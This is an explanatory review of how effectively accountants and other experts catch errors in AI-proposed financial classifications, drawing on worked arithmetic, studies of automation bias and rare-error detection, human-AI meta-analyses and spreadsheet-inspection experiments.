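# Effectiveness of expert human review of AI-assisted financial classifications

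## Financial classification and the reviewer's task

Financial classification means assigning a transaction, balance, document or borrower to a category that determines how an organisation records it, reports it or makes a decision about it. Bookkeepers, accountants and loan officers used to do this by hand or with simple rules. AI systems now often propose the category first, so the expert's job changes from choosing a category to judging the software's choice. Accounting firms and software vendors call this arrangement a "human in the loop" and present it as the safeguard against the software's mistakes.

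The effectiveness of expert review as a safeguard depends on how many of the AI's wrong classifications the expert corrects, how many of its right ones the expert wrongly changes, and whether the expert actually examines them. Researchers have rarely measured this on accounting entries. Most of the evidence comes from auditing, lending and laboratory tasks, and applies only partly to bookkeeping.

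### Six kinds of classification

- The ledger account of a payment. The ledger is the set of accounts in which a business records its transactions. Dong, Jonnalagedda and colleagues (2025), in *Transaction Categorization with Relational Deep Learning in QuickBooks*, give two examples from Intuit's bookkeeping software for small businesses: fuel from an ExxonMobil station might go to "Transportation", and an electricity bill to "Utilities".
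- Cost or asset. New brake pads for a delivery van are a cost of the year. The van itself is an asset, and the business spreads its price over the years of use.
- The section of the cash flow statement. This statement sorts cash movements into operating, investing and financing. Paying the driver is operating, buying the van is investing, and repaying the bank loan behind it is financing.
- Current or non-current debt. International rules treat a loan due within twelve months of the reporting date as current. Under the IASB's *Classification of Liabilities as Current or Non-current* (2020), from the International Accounting Standards Board, that holds even if the bank agrees to a long extension after the reporting date and before the company approves its accounts.
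- The data tag in a company filing. Companies listed in the United States attach a machine-readable label to each figure in their financial statements. If a company puts the tag for total revenue on the sales of one division, the printed page is still correct, but every database that reads the tag picks up the wrong number.
- The risk class of a loan. Examiners at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, sort weak loans into special mention, substandard, doubtful and loss, and call the rest "pass". By the definitions in the OCC's *Rating Credit Risk* (2001), a borrower with falling sales and margins might belong in special mention, which covers potential weaknesses. Substandard requires a well-defined one.

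### A 600,000 dollar software cost

Suppose a company pays $600,000 for software for its own use on the first day of its financial year. It can expense the payment, charging all of it against that year's profit, or capitalise it, recording an asset and writing it off in equal parts over five years.

| | Expense at once | Capitalise over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Charge in year 1 | $600,000 | $120,000 |
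| Charge in each of years 2 to 5 | $0 | $120,000 |
| Total charge | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Asset left at the end of year 1 | $0 | $480,000 |

First-year profit before tax differs by 480,000 dollars. The difference reverses by 120,000 dollars a year over the next four years, so only the timing of the profit is wrong. But for a company whose profit is around a million dollars, that timing can determine whether it seems to have had a good year.

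The books balance either way, because double-entry bookkeeping requires each entry to have equal debits and credits. To expense the payment, the bookkeeper debits software expense and credits the bank account, 600,000 each. To capitalise it, they debit an asset account instead, and at year end they debit 120,000 to an expense account and credit the same amount against the asset. Capitalising the payment therefore leaves the year-end books with 480,000 more in assets and, before tax, 480,000 more in owners' equity than expensing it.

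Reconciliation, the comparison of two records that ought to agree, doesn't help find classification errors. The bank statement, the ledger and the supplier's statement all show the same 600,000 dollar payment however it is classified, so somebody has to ask what the money bought.

The choice of account also affects the cash flow statement. A company ordinarily reports a capitalised payment under investing and an expensed one under operating, so a single wrong account puts 600,000 dollars in the wrong section. In *The Statement of Cash Flows*, the chief accountant of the US Securities and Exchange Commission asks auditors to test directly for such classification errors, because reconciling the statement to the balance sheet and income statement is not enough. He calls the cash flow statement a leading area of restatements (corrections to published accounts). He is also unpersuaded by companies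 that call such an error immaterial because it affects only classification.

### From proposal to audit

Dong and colleagues report that QuickBooks alone takes in about 6.2 billion transactions a year, too many for people to review each one carefully. A typical workflow prioritizes transactions for review in the following order.

1. The software proposes a category. The QuickBooks model first looks for similar past transactions of the same company and reuses their categories. A neural network handles what is left.
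2. It attaches a confidence score, a number for how likely the proposal is to be right.
3. The score, the amount or a fixed rule sends the item one of two ways: straight into the ledger, or into a review queue of items that wait for a person. Intuit lets its Accounting Agent post some items without asking, for instance bank receipts that match an invoice. Botkeeper, a bookkeeping automation company in Accounting Today's *AI in accounting*, began with people reviewing every proposal, then only those below 99% confidence, and later removed the reviewers altogether.
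4. The reviewer approves the proposal or overrides it, which means replacing it with another category, rightly or wrongly. This step can be very quick. As Intuit's *Learn about Accounting Agent features* explains, QuickBooks groups high-confidence proposals as "Ready to post", and the user can review them and post the whole group with one click.
5. At the end of the month or year somebody more senior signs off the accounts. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AccountAgent*, describe a design in which a person must confirm the period close and no single role can both record and approve a transaction.
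6. For companies that have an external audit, an independent auditor then examines the finished statements.

The reviewer at step 4 and the auditor at step 6 both check classifications, but their jobs differ. The reviewer works for the preparer (the company itself, or the firm that keeps its books), sees single items before the accounts are final, and can change them. The auditor comes afterwards, tests selected items and controls, and gives an opinion on whether the statements are fair "in all material respects". Any error the auditor catches is therefore one the reviewer missed. The reviewer is expected to correct a 300 dollar purchase posted to the wrong account, but an error that small almost never concerns the auditor. Because of these differences, evidence on how auditors treat AI advice applies to step 4 only by analogy.

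The confidence score deserves some suspicion, since the whole queue depends on it. *Learning from Accountants* (2026), a Northeastern University post by a researcher who works with the invoice software vendor PredictAP, explains that a score of 90% should mean that nine in ten "comparable" proposals are right, but invoices differ in so many ways that "comparable" has no clear meaning. Suppose 100 invoices all score 90%, and the software gets 89 of 90 repeat bills right but only one of ten bills from new suppliers. The score is exactly correct on average but useless for the ten invoices that most need a reviewer. Accountants also differ in how much they heed the score. A study summarised by Stanford Graduate School of Business found that junior staff were more likely to accept a proposal that the system had flagged as uncertain.

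The reviewer's decisions also feed back into step 1. Northeastern University reports that PredictAP retrains its models daily on customers' corrections. Botkeeper's founder, Enrico Palmerino, warns in Accounting Today that a user who leaves a mistake uncorrected teaches the system to repeat it.

### Edge cases

An edge case is an item whose right category depends on context, judgment or facts that the AI system does not have. Missing context is probably the most common cause. A charge at a petrol station is nearly always a vehicle expense, and Intuit's agent categorises it without help. A charge from Amazon could be for printer paper, a laptop or a personal gift, and the bank line would look the same. The agent can therefore draft a message asking the client what the purchase was for.

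New kinds of transaction cause trouble for a different reason, which is that the software relies on how the company classified past transactions. Dong and colleagues tested their model on 15,000 transactions from 7,500 companies. Its first suggestion matched the category on record 68.67% of the time. The figure was 78.64% where the company had used that category before and 20.84% where it had not. These figures imply that categories new to the company made up about a sixth of the test and more than two fifths of the mismatches. The transactions date from late 2023 and the test ran offline, so the figures don't measure the error rate of a current product. The test also didn't involve a reviewer. But one would expect any system that learns from precedent to make more errors on unfamiliar items.

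Other rules require judgment, including the one for software costs. Under existing US guidance, the accounting firm RSM explains, the classification depends on the nature of the cost and the stage of the project. That suited projects with a clear sequence of stages, but developers who plan, build and test in short cycles have no such sequence, and companies have applied the rule inconsistently. The US standard-setter's replacement, ASU 2025-06, drops the stages. RSM says a company will instead capitalise costs once management has authorised and committed to funding the project and completion and use are probable, provided no significant development uncertainty remains. That last test is easy for a standard business system but harder for a riskier project, a difficulty the standard-setter acknowledges, according to Crowe's *FASB Revises Internal-Use Software Cost Guidance*. A commentator in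 Thomson Reuters also expects auditors to struggle to evaluate management's judgments.

The new rule becomes compulsory for annual periods beginning after 15 December 2027, and companies may adopt it early, according to Quantify's *ASU 2025-06*. So in late 2026, two companies with the same invoice may correctly classify it differently. In such cases, even software that reads invoices accurately can't determine the correct classification without information about which rule the company follows.

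A domain expert can mostly add facts from outside the record and knowledge of which facts matter. An invoice that reads "systems project, phase 2" doesn't show whether the money went on configuring software or on training staff, which is ordinarily an expense, but an accountant can ring the project manager to find out. Classifying debt similarly requires someone to check the loan agreement. ICAEW's *Long-term debt with covenants* (2022) explains that, under the international rules, a loan is non-current only if the borrower has the right, at the reporting date, to defer payment for at least twelve months. Covenants (promises to the lender, such as a cap on total debt) can take that right away. EY (2022) adds that only covenants the company must meet on or before the reporting date affect this right. BDO (2026) gives more than thirty pages of guidance on the distinction between current and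 non-current.

The OCC handbook gives the example of a borrower in the third year of a seven-year loan. The borrower has made every payment on time, but its business is weakening and its projected cash flow will not cover next year's payments. The loan needs a worse rating now, even though the payment history shows no problem.

All this assumes that the expert has access to the facts. Even a skilled accountant who sees only the bank line and the proposed category has no more information about the Amazon purchase than the software has.

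### When experts disagree about the right answer

Counting errors requires knowing the right answer, which is less certain than one would assume from most accuracy figures. In the QuickBooks test, the "right" category was whatever the company's user had recorded. Dong and colleagues note that different users put the same transaction in different categories. A mismatch may therefore be a mistake by the software, a mistake by the user or a harmless difference in convention, and these cannot be told apart from the 68.67% alone.

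Using specialists helps but doesn't remove the problem. For *Categorising SME Bank Transactions with Machine Learning and Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), experts at a partner company labelled small businesses' transactions by hand, and the researchers treated those labels as correct when training and testing the model. If an expert misreads a kind of payment, the model learns the error and then scores well for repeating it. Unclear instructions cause the same problem across a whole organisation. A blog post by the vendor PredictAP cites a 2023 audit in Salt Lake County, which found that vague guidance had led staff to put similar spending in different accounts.

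Bank supervisors expect to disagree with banks about loan ratings. In a 2018 case reported by the OCC, a bank appealed a substandard rating and proposed special mention instead, citing the borrower's plans to reduce its debt. A panel of three senior examiners sided with the original team, which had pointed to falling earnings and to forecasts that the borrower could repay only 40% of its debt in seven years. In a case in the OCC's *Appeals Process* (2003), however, the ombudsman found that two loans examiners had rated special mention could have been rated pass. The OCC also tolerates some disagreement. Examiners rate a sample of loans, compare their ratings with the bank's, and generally start looking for root causes when the ratings differ on more than 5% of the loans or 3% of the dollar amount.

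A panel decides which category will stand, but that category is not necessarily the true one. A panel is still about the best method available for judgment calls, and its limits suggest how to read studies of review. When the rule and the facts are clear, a wrong category is an error. When competent people would disagree, a company's written policy can settle the answer for its own books. Without such a policy, an override may only replace one defensible view with another.

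Researchers can get around this difficulty in two ways. They can plant known errors among the items under review, so that the right answer is not in dispute. They can also use a blind re-check, in which a second expert classifies the items without seeing the AI's proposal or the first reviewer's decision. The second expert works blind because someone who has seen the proposal may agree with it for the same bad reasons as the first reviewer.

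### Terms for what reviewers do

The detection rate is the share of the AI's errors shown to a reviewer that the reviewer corrects. The wrongful change rate is the share of the AI's correct proposals that the reviewer changes to something wrong. If a reviewer sees 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are wrong, and corrects 60 of the 100, the detection rate is 60%. If they also wrongly change 18 of the 900 correct ones, the wrongful change rate is 2%. Neither rate covers errors that the software posted without review, so a company can have a high detection rate and still have many errors in its ledger. The combined effect of the two rates on accuracy depends on how often the AI is wrong.

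Automation bias is accepting a machine's output when available evidence shows that it is wrong. A reviewer who approves "software asset" with an invoice for staff training open on the screen may be showing automation bias. A reviewer who had no invoice made a different kind of mistake, which calls for better information. Algorithm aversion is discounting a machine's advice more than the same advice from a person. Frequent overrides don't establish aversion, since the AI may often be wrong. To show it, a researcher has to give people identical advice, labelled as coming from either a machine or a person, and compare how much they discount it.

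Rubber-stamping means approving items without a check that could have found an error. David Wood, an accounting professor at Brigham Young University, says in Accounting Today that people given a routine task "click and click and click and click and don't think". A rubber-stamped entry can still be correct, and most will be if the software is accurate, so the habit is hard to detect in ordinary records. A reviewer who approves 98% of proposals may be checking each one against the invoice and finding few errors, or may be approving them without opening the invoices.

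## When review improves accuracy and when reviewers stop checking

Review can leave the books less accurate than the software's proposals, even when the reviewer opens every invoice, because reviewers sometimes change correct proposals to wrong ones. Whether review helps depends on the share of proposals in the queue that are wrong (e), the detection rate (d) and the wrongful change rate (f).

### The condition for review to help

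Take a queue of N proposals, of which e·N are wrong. The reviewer corrects a share d of those, which removes e·d·N errors. The other (1 − e)·N proposals are right, and the reviewer changes a share f of them to something wrong, which adds (1 − e)·f·N errors. Review therefore lowers the number of errors only if

e·d > (1 − e)·f

or, solved for the error rate, only if e is above f / (d + f). Replacing one wrong category with another leaves the count unchanged.

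Suppose the AI is wrong on 1% of items, and the reviewer finds half of its errors but wrongly changes 1% of its correct proposals. In 10,000 proposals, the reviewer corrects 50 of the 100 errors and adds 99 new ones, leaving 149. Correct proposals outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1, so wrongly changing even 1% of them adds more errors than the reviewer removes. At these rates, review improves accuracy only when the AI is wrong on more than about 2% of items. As the AI becomes more accurate, the reviewer has to be more careful about overriding it to avoid adding more errors than they correct.

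This counts every error equally. The review may still be worthwhile if the 50 corrections concern large software purchases and the 99 new mistakes concern stationery. A firm could instead weight each error by its amount.

The condition also means that reviewers must correct more wrong answers than they introduce by overriding right ones. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a related result for cases where the final decision always follows the human and the AI when they agree. The pair is then more accurate than either alone only if it settles most disagreements in favour of whichever was right. They examine seven medical studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The studies' published counts are detailed enough to calculate e, d and f.

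| | Knee MRI scans | Colorectal video clips |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong (e) | 19.8% | 27.1% |
| AI errors the clinicians corrected (d) | 66.3% | 41.8% |
| Right AI answers they changed to wrong (f) | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 80.2% | 72.9% |
| Accuracy of the final decisions | 77.3% | 80.2% |

The radiologists reading knee scans were much better at finding the AI's errors, but they made the results worse because they also overrode one in five of its correct answers. A detection rate alone therefore can't show that review helps. In four of the seven studies, the clinicians' overrides did more harm than good, and in all four the AI was more accurate than the clinicians working alone.

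The conditions in these studies differ from those in bookkeeping. The clinicians committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, the knee study used a simulated AI, and the AI error rates were far above what a firm would accept in its ledger.

### Errors that never reach the reviewer

The condition applies only to items in the review queue. Suppose software classifies 10,000 items and gets 500 wrong. The firm sends a reviewer the 1,500 items with the lowest confidence scores, which include 300 of the errors. The other 8,500 items, including 200 errors, go into the ledger without review.

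| | No review | d = 70%, f = 2% | d = 20%, f = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors posted without review | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| AI errors left in the queue | 300 | 90 | 240 |
| Errors the reviewer adds | 0 | 24 | 6 |
| Total | 500 | 314 | 446 |

Both reviewers pass the test easily because a fifth of their queue is wrong. But the hasty reviewer removes only a net 54 errors, and even a perfect reviewer would leave 200. The careful reviewer catches 70% of the errors in the queue, which is 42% of all the errors the software made, and the 42% is what matters to someone relying on the ledger.

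Sending every item to review, with d at 70% and f at 2%, would leave 340 errors, up from 314. The confident items have an error rate of 2.4%, a little below the break-even rate of 2.8%, so the reviewer would correct 140 errors there and add 166. This result depends heavily on f, and a reviewer probably spoils fewer of the confident items because they are mostly routine. If f were 0.5% on those items, the reviewer would add only about 42 errors, and reviewing everything would clearly improve accuracy, though perhaps not by enough to justify the wages. A firm can't decide whether to review everything without measuring d and f separately on each group of items.

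*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a system for US food assistance in which an AI flags possible payment errors and staff try to correct them. When the AI flagged only 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached their target by reviewing flagged cases alone, and 25 did when staff also carried out ordinary review of unflagged cases. The combined approach was more vulnerable to failed corrections than to missed flags, because no one checked a flagged case again after the first reviewer dealt with it. Bookkeeping queues often have the same weakness. The simulation's success rates are assumptions, so it can't show how well real caseworkers would do.

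### Calibration and sorting

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the share of correct answers among the items that receive it. To test this, a firm groups past items by score and compares each group's average score with the share that turned out to be correct. The firm has to include items with high scores that nobody reviewed, because otherwise the test won't cover the scores that matter most.

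Calibrated software still misclassifies some high-confidence items. In the routing example, the scores for the 8,500 high-confidence items could average 97.6% and be perfectly calibrated, with about 200 of the items wrong.

Calibration also doesn't guarantee a useful queue. If the software gives all 10,000 items a score of 95% and 9,500 are right, the scores are calibrated but can't sort the items. A queue of 1,500 would be a random draw with about 75 errors, and the careful reviewer would leave 476 errors in the ledger instead of 314. Sorting requires wrong proposals to get lower scores than right ones. Researchers measure this with the AUC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right proposal has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores sort no better than chance.

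*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared AI advisers that were each right 66% of the time but whose scores differed in how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. When the scores did this better, participants were more likely to exceed both their own unaided accuracy and the AI's, and their average gain was larger. This is decent evidence that people can use a good score. However, the AI was wrong a third of the time, and accountants may respond differently to low scores, as the finding about junior staff accepting uncertain proposals suggests.

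Calibration matters most when a firm uses a fixed cutoff. If it posts every item scored above 99% without review, and only 95% of those items are right, it gets at least five times as many errors as it expected. A firm that reviews the 1,500 lowest-scoring items each month doesn't have this problem, as long as the scores rank the items correctly.

### Why two opinions can count as one

A second opinion is valuable when it rarely repeats the mistakes of the first. Suppose the AI is wrong on 5% of items and an accountant working alone is wrong on 10%. If their mistakes are independent, the accountant correctly classifies 90% of the items the AI gets wrong, and comparing the two answers would expose those errors. Campagner and colleagues describe this independence as an idealised assumption, which requires that neither side has the other's answer when forming its own. A review queue breaks this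 assumption because it shows the accountant the AI's answer from the start.

An accountant who has seen the proposal asks whether anything is wrong with "software asset" rather than what the payment was for. Most plausible categories are easy to justify once suggested, so the reviewer may look only for details that fit. Plausible errors are then the most likely to be missed, and the detection rate could be far below the 90% that independent judgment would give. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) that fits this account. Wrong AI recommendations lowered the accuracy of radiologists at every level of experience, which would not have happened if the radiologists had formed their judgments independently.

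Hiding the software's proposal from the accountant helps, but both may still rely on the same misleading evidence, such as an invoice that reads "systems project, phase 2". People seem to underestimate this overlap. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a study by Agarwal and colleagues (2023) in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own assessments. An accountant who treats two readings of the same invoice as independent will be too confident when they agree.

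This is a reason to value a reviewer who calls the project manager over one who rereads the invoice. A firm could also have accountants classify items before they see the software's proposal, but doing that for every item would lose most of the time the software was meant to save.

### When a check is worth the reviewer's time

So far d has been a fixed property of the reviewer. In practice reviewers choose how hard to look, and looking costs them time.

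Suppose that checking a proposal properly, by opening and reading the invoice, takes $2 worth of the reviewer's time and finds 70% of errors. Suppose also that each missed error costs the reviewer $50 in rework, embarrassment or a worse appraisal. If a proposal has probability p of being wrong, checking it saves the reviewer an expected p × 0.7 × 50 = 35p dollars. That exceeds $2 only if p is above 5.7%.

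The firm loses 500 dollars from the same error, so a check saves it 350p dollars, and it wants every proposal with an error rate above 0.57% checked. Between this threshold and the reviewer's, checks are worthwhile for the firm but not for the reviewer, who reasonably skips them. For a proposal with a 2% chance of being wrong, a check is worth 7 dollars to the firm and 70 cents to the reviewer.

Even if a strict employer charged the reviewer the full 500 dollars for a missed error, the expected loss would be 50 dollars if colleagues traced only one such error in ten back to whoever approved it.

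In the routing example, the queue's 20% error rate is far above both thresholds, so the reviewer has good reason to check. The confident items have a 2.4% error rate, which falls between the two thresholds. If a manager orders staff to review those items as well, staff will probably approve most of them without checking.

If a reviewer wrongly changes 2% of correct proposals and each wrongful change also costs 500 dollars, the firm's own threshold for requiring review rises from 0.57% to 3.3%. The firm therefore should not demand more checking from reviewers who often introduce errors.

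Under these assumptions, a more accurate AI can leave more errors in the final result. At an error rate of 10%, the reviewer checks all 1,000 proposals and misses 30 of the 100 errors. If an upgrade cuts the rate to 5%, checking is no longer worthwhile for the reviewer, so the reviewer stops and all 50 errors remain.

That jump depends on checking being all or nothing. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, models a worker who can check for any length of time, with each further minute finding less. In its example, an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten to repair, and 600 to deal with if it gets through. Checking is then worthwhile whenever the AI's error rate is above about 0.85%. Above that threshold, a worker with correct beliefs lets errors through at the same 0.85% rate however good the AI is, so a better AI saves checking time but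 doesn't improve the final quality. By the paper's formula, the worker spends about 12 minutes on a draft when 10% of drafts are wrong, and about 4 when 2% are.

Mistaken beliefs about the AI's error rate do more damage. A worker who thinks the AI is wrong 1% of the time when the true figure is 10% will check for under a minute and miss errors in about 8.5% of drafts. The worker appears about 12 minutes faster per task, but the task takes 33.5 minutes longer overall once someone has dealt with the consequences. When Lijo tested this with AI models as reviewers, the misinformed reviewer checked less and missed more errors, though he says the test provides no direct evidence about people.

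Reviewers also have to check many items to learn how accurate the software is. By the standard formula, someone has to check about 523 items in a row and find them all correct to be 95% confident that the error rate is below the firm's 0.57%. A reviewer who has stopped checking gets no such evidence and won't notice if the software gets worse.

By this arithmetic, making checks cheaper looks like the most promising remedy. If showing the invoice beside the proposal cuts the cost of a check from 2 dollars to 20 cents, the reviewer's threshold drops to 0.57%, the level the firm wanted when checks cost 2 dollars. Research on automation bias also suggests that easier checks help. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, review 35 studies and conclude that people who put more effort into verification are less complacent about wrong recommendations. They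 also cite earlier work linking harder verification to more undue trust.

### Small differences in ability, large differences in behaviour

When a check costs 2 dollars, a small difference in skill can also determine whether an unbiased reviewer checks every proposal or none. A reviewer who finds 70% of errors has a threshold of 5.7%, while one who finds 75% has a threshold of 5.3%. If the AI is wrong on 5.5% of 1,000 proposals, the better reviewer checks them all and leaves about 14 errors, while the other checks none and leaves all 55.

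Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, study this kind of divergence in a more general model. A worker can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI and accept the result, or hand it over and check. Workers differ in how efficiently they do the task themselves and how reliably they find AI errors for a given effort. If they find one, they redo the task. The chance of success after handing it over is therefore

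AI success rate + (AI failure rate × chance of detection × worker's own success rate)

The worker weighs success against effort. The employer has more at stake in success and bears only part of the worker's effort, so the two can disagree about the best way to work. The worker's payoff changes in proportion to the share of tasks handed to the AI, so the worker does best by handing over all of them or none, and a tiny change in ability can switch the best choice from one to the other.

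In the paper's illustration, a worker classifying by hand is right 75% of the time and the AI is right 65% of the time. Both abilities run from 0 to 1. The formulas give the following results for four workers.

| Efficiency by hand | Ability to verify | Best choice for the worker | Tasks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.34 | Does everything by hand | 75.0% |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | Hands everything over and checks | 74.3% |
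| 0.8 | 1.00 | Hands everything over and checks | 81.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.10 | Hands everything over, no checks | 65.0% |

The workers in the top two rows are nearly identical but work in completely different ways. The slightly better verifier gets slightly worse results, because they verify just well enough for delegating to the AI to save them effort. Only a strong verifier does clearly better with the AI. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi also find that a more capable AI can lower quality among workers who are efficient by hand but poor at verifying, because they start delegating work they used to do well.

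It is less clear how much of this applies to a review queue. The sharp jumps occur between doing the task by hand and handing it over, and a bookkeeper whose software has already proposed a category usually doesn't have that choice. In the model, among workers who have handed over the task, checking effort rises smoothly from zero as verification ability improves. The jump would return if each check required a fixed amount of effort, such as finding and opening an invoice, as with the two reviewers above.

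The model also leaves out cases where a reviewer changes a correct answer to a wrong one, which makes checking look safer than it is. This affects the one exercise with real data, in which one clinician read 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician alone was fully right on 44.7% of cases, the AI alone on 36.8%, and the clinician with the AI on 39.5%. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi infer from these figures that the clinician detected 9.3% of the AI's errors. But a clinician who corrected many more errors and also made some correct answers wrong could have produced the same 39.5%. The researchers present the exercise as a way to connect data to the model, not as a validation, and their conference slides list estimation in real domains as future work.

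A model like this can show only that reviewers might stop checking even if they are rational, correctly informed and unbiased. An employer who sees rubber-stamping therefore can't conclude that staff need training about bias. Data are needed to determine whether real reviewers stop for the reason in the model, and to estimate every number in the formulas.

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people follow the machine without consulting contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they have seen the evidence and follow the machine anyway. The cost of checking can't explain the strong kind. A reviewer who never opens the invoice may be saving 2 dollars, but one who reads an invoice for staff training and still approves "software asset" saves nothing, because the check has already been done.

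### Rare errors and attention

Even a reviewer who intends to check everything may miss more errors when errors are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mainly in visual search, such as looking for a weapon in luggage or a tumour in a scan. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiments have raised miss rates from 10% to between 30% and 40% by making targets rarer. In one artificial baggage task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

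People seem to demand more evidence before reporting a target, and they may also stop searching sooner. Caruso and colleagues note that the effect comes mainly from such shifts in people's thresholds, not from a reduced ability to tell targets apart. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They compared 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. Fatigue, which researchers have studied in loan officers, is a separate possible cause.

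If something similar happens in bookkeeping, much of the benefit of better software could disappear. For illustration, suppose an upgrade cuts the AI's error rate from 10% to 3%, while the reviewer's miss rate rises from 10% to 40%. Per 1,000 proposals, the reviewer would miss 10 errors before the upgrade and 12 after it.

A second reviewer may help less than expected. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) argues that the low-prevalence effect doesn't cancel out when several people label the same item, because they all lean towards "nothing here". *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as particularly stubborn. According to *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewards can reduce it, which suggests that attention and incentives aren't entirely separate explanations.

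The main doubt about applying these findings to accounting is that they may depend on feedback. In several of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues discuss, people missed rare targets more often only when they learned after each trial whether they had been right. Repeated confirmation that no target was present taught them not to expect one. Without feedback, the effect often disappeared. In some categorization tasks it reversed, and people included more borderline cases in a category as it became rare.

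Assigning accounts is more like sorting than searching a scan, and reviewers seldom learn whether an approval was right. So a bookkeeper who sees few real errors might start overriding harmless differences in convention instead of missing more errors. That would raise f rather than lower d, but it would still make the condition for review to help harder to meet.

### Pooled experiments on humans and AI

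In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared human-AI combinations with humans alone and AI alone. They measured differences in average performance in standard deviations (Hedges' g). On average, the combinations performed better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23).

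For review, the average matters less than whether the human or the AI was more accurate alone. Adding the AI improved on the human's accuracy when the human was more accurate (g = 0.46), but adding the human made results worse than the AI's own when the AI was more accurate (g = −0.54). That loss is what one would expect if people changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse, as in the knee study.

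Those experiments mostly used older, non-generative AI. The same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, now maintain an automated update, in which AI agents find the papers, extract the figures and pool them. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) covers 420 papers about generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier set. The pattern was the same, with humans and AI together doing better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments also tested the AI by itself. The researchers checked the agents' work on 30 papers at each stage, so some extraction errors probably remain.

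Human-AI combinations did better when humans and the AI handled different parts of a task, which is mildly encouraging for routing. But this association comes from very different studies, and the researchers warn against treating it as causal.

People and automated aids can perform poorly together because people trust the aid too little. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested 127 people on a detection task with an automated aid. They consistently performed worse than they would have with the best possible use of the aid. The researchers attribute the usual shortfall in such tasks to people relying on aids too little.

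Neither average is a good forecast of how well review would work on an accounting queue. The 2026 update excludes simple predictive models and shallow classifiers, which some bookkeeping software still uses, and results vary widely between experiments in both analyses. An accountant may also know facts that aren't in the record, and experiments that show the human and the AI the same material can't measure how many errors those facts would have exposed.

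## Experiments with planted errors

When no AI is involved, people who search spreadsheets for planted errors usually find a little over half of them. This figure is the baseline for any claim that AI makes review worse, because a reviewer who misses 45% of an AI's mistakes may be doing no worse than usual.

### How much people find without AI

In *An empirical study of spreadsheet error-finding performance* (1993), Galletta, Abraham and colleagues asked 30 certified public accountants (CPAs) and 30 MBA students to check six small spreadsheets, each with up to two planted errors. On average they found about 55% of the errors, although the researchers describe them as simple and conspicuous. Experienced spreadsheet users worked faster than novices but found no more of the formula errors. The CPAs were better at finding accounting errors, which gives some support to having accountants review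 accounting entries. But according to *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007), the CPAs caught only slightly more errors than the students.

Galletta, Hartzel and colleagues (1996), in *Spreadsheet Presentation and Error Detection*, had 113 MBA students search for eight errors. The students found about half. Those who worked on paper found more errors but took longer than those who worked on a screen.

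Adding reviewers helps less than one might expect. Panko (1999), in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, gave 60 information systems students a spreadsheet with eight planted errors and tried to stop them from rushing. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors and overestimated how well they had done. They then inspected the spreadsheet again in groups of three, which found 83%. The groups found no new errors and only pooled what their members had already found, and one group left out an error that a member had found alone.

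If the students had missed errors independently of one another, groups of three would have found about 95% of them (1 − 0.37³). The shortfall suggests that people tend to miss the same errors. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) pools the individual results of every possible trio of its participants and finds that the trios would have corrected a similar share, 81% on average. So a firm that adds a second and third reviewer should expect diminishing returns, at least if they all look at the same material.

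*The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) used errors that people had made naturally, which avoids the risk that planted errors are unusually easy or unusually hard to find. The participants didn't know whether their spreadsheet contained any errors. They found 54 of 97, or 56%, which is very close to the results with planted errors. Two programs designed to check spreadsheets, which long predate current AI systems, were almost useless, and the few errors they found were mostly of the kind that people also find easily.

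The participants found only 48% of the errors that came from faulty planning or reasoning rather than faulty execution. Most classification errors are probably reasoning errors. For example, when someone wrongly capitalises the cost of staff training, the entry contains no typo or other visible slip.

Proofreading shows a similar difference. *Thinking is Bad* (2008), a summary of research on human error, reports that proofreaders catch 85% to 95% of misspellings that produce a non-word, such as "ther" for "there", but only about 70% of those that produce another real word, such as "love" for "live". A payment in the wrong account is more like the second kind, because the account exists and looks normal.

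The same summary reports that people get 95% to 98% of formulas right when they write them but find only 50% to 60% of planted errors when they inspect them. The first figure is a percentage of all formulas and the second is a percentage of errors, so comparing them doesn't show that AI moves accountants from a task they do well to one they do badly. If 3 of 100 formulas are wrong and an inspector finds 55% of those errors, one or two wrong formulas remain, so about 99% are right.

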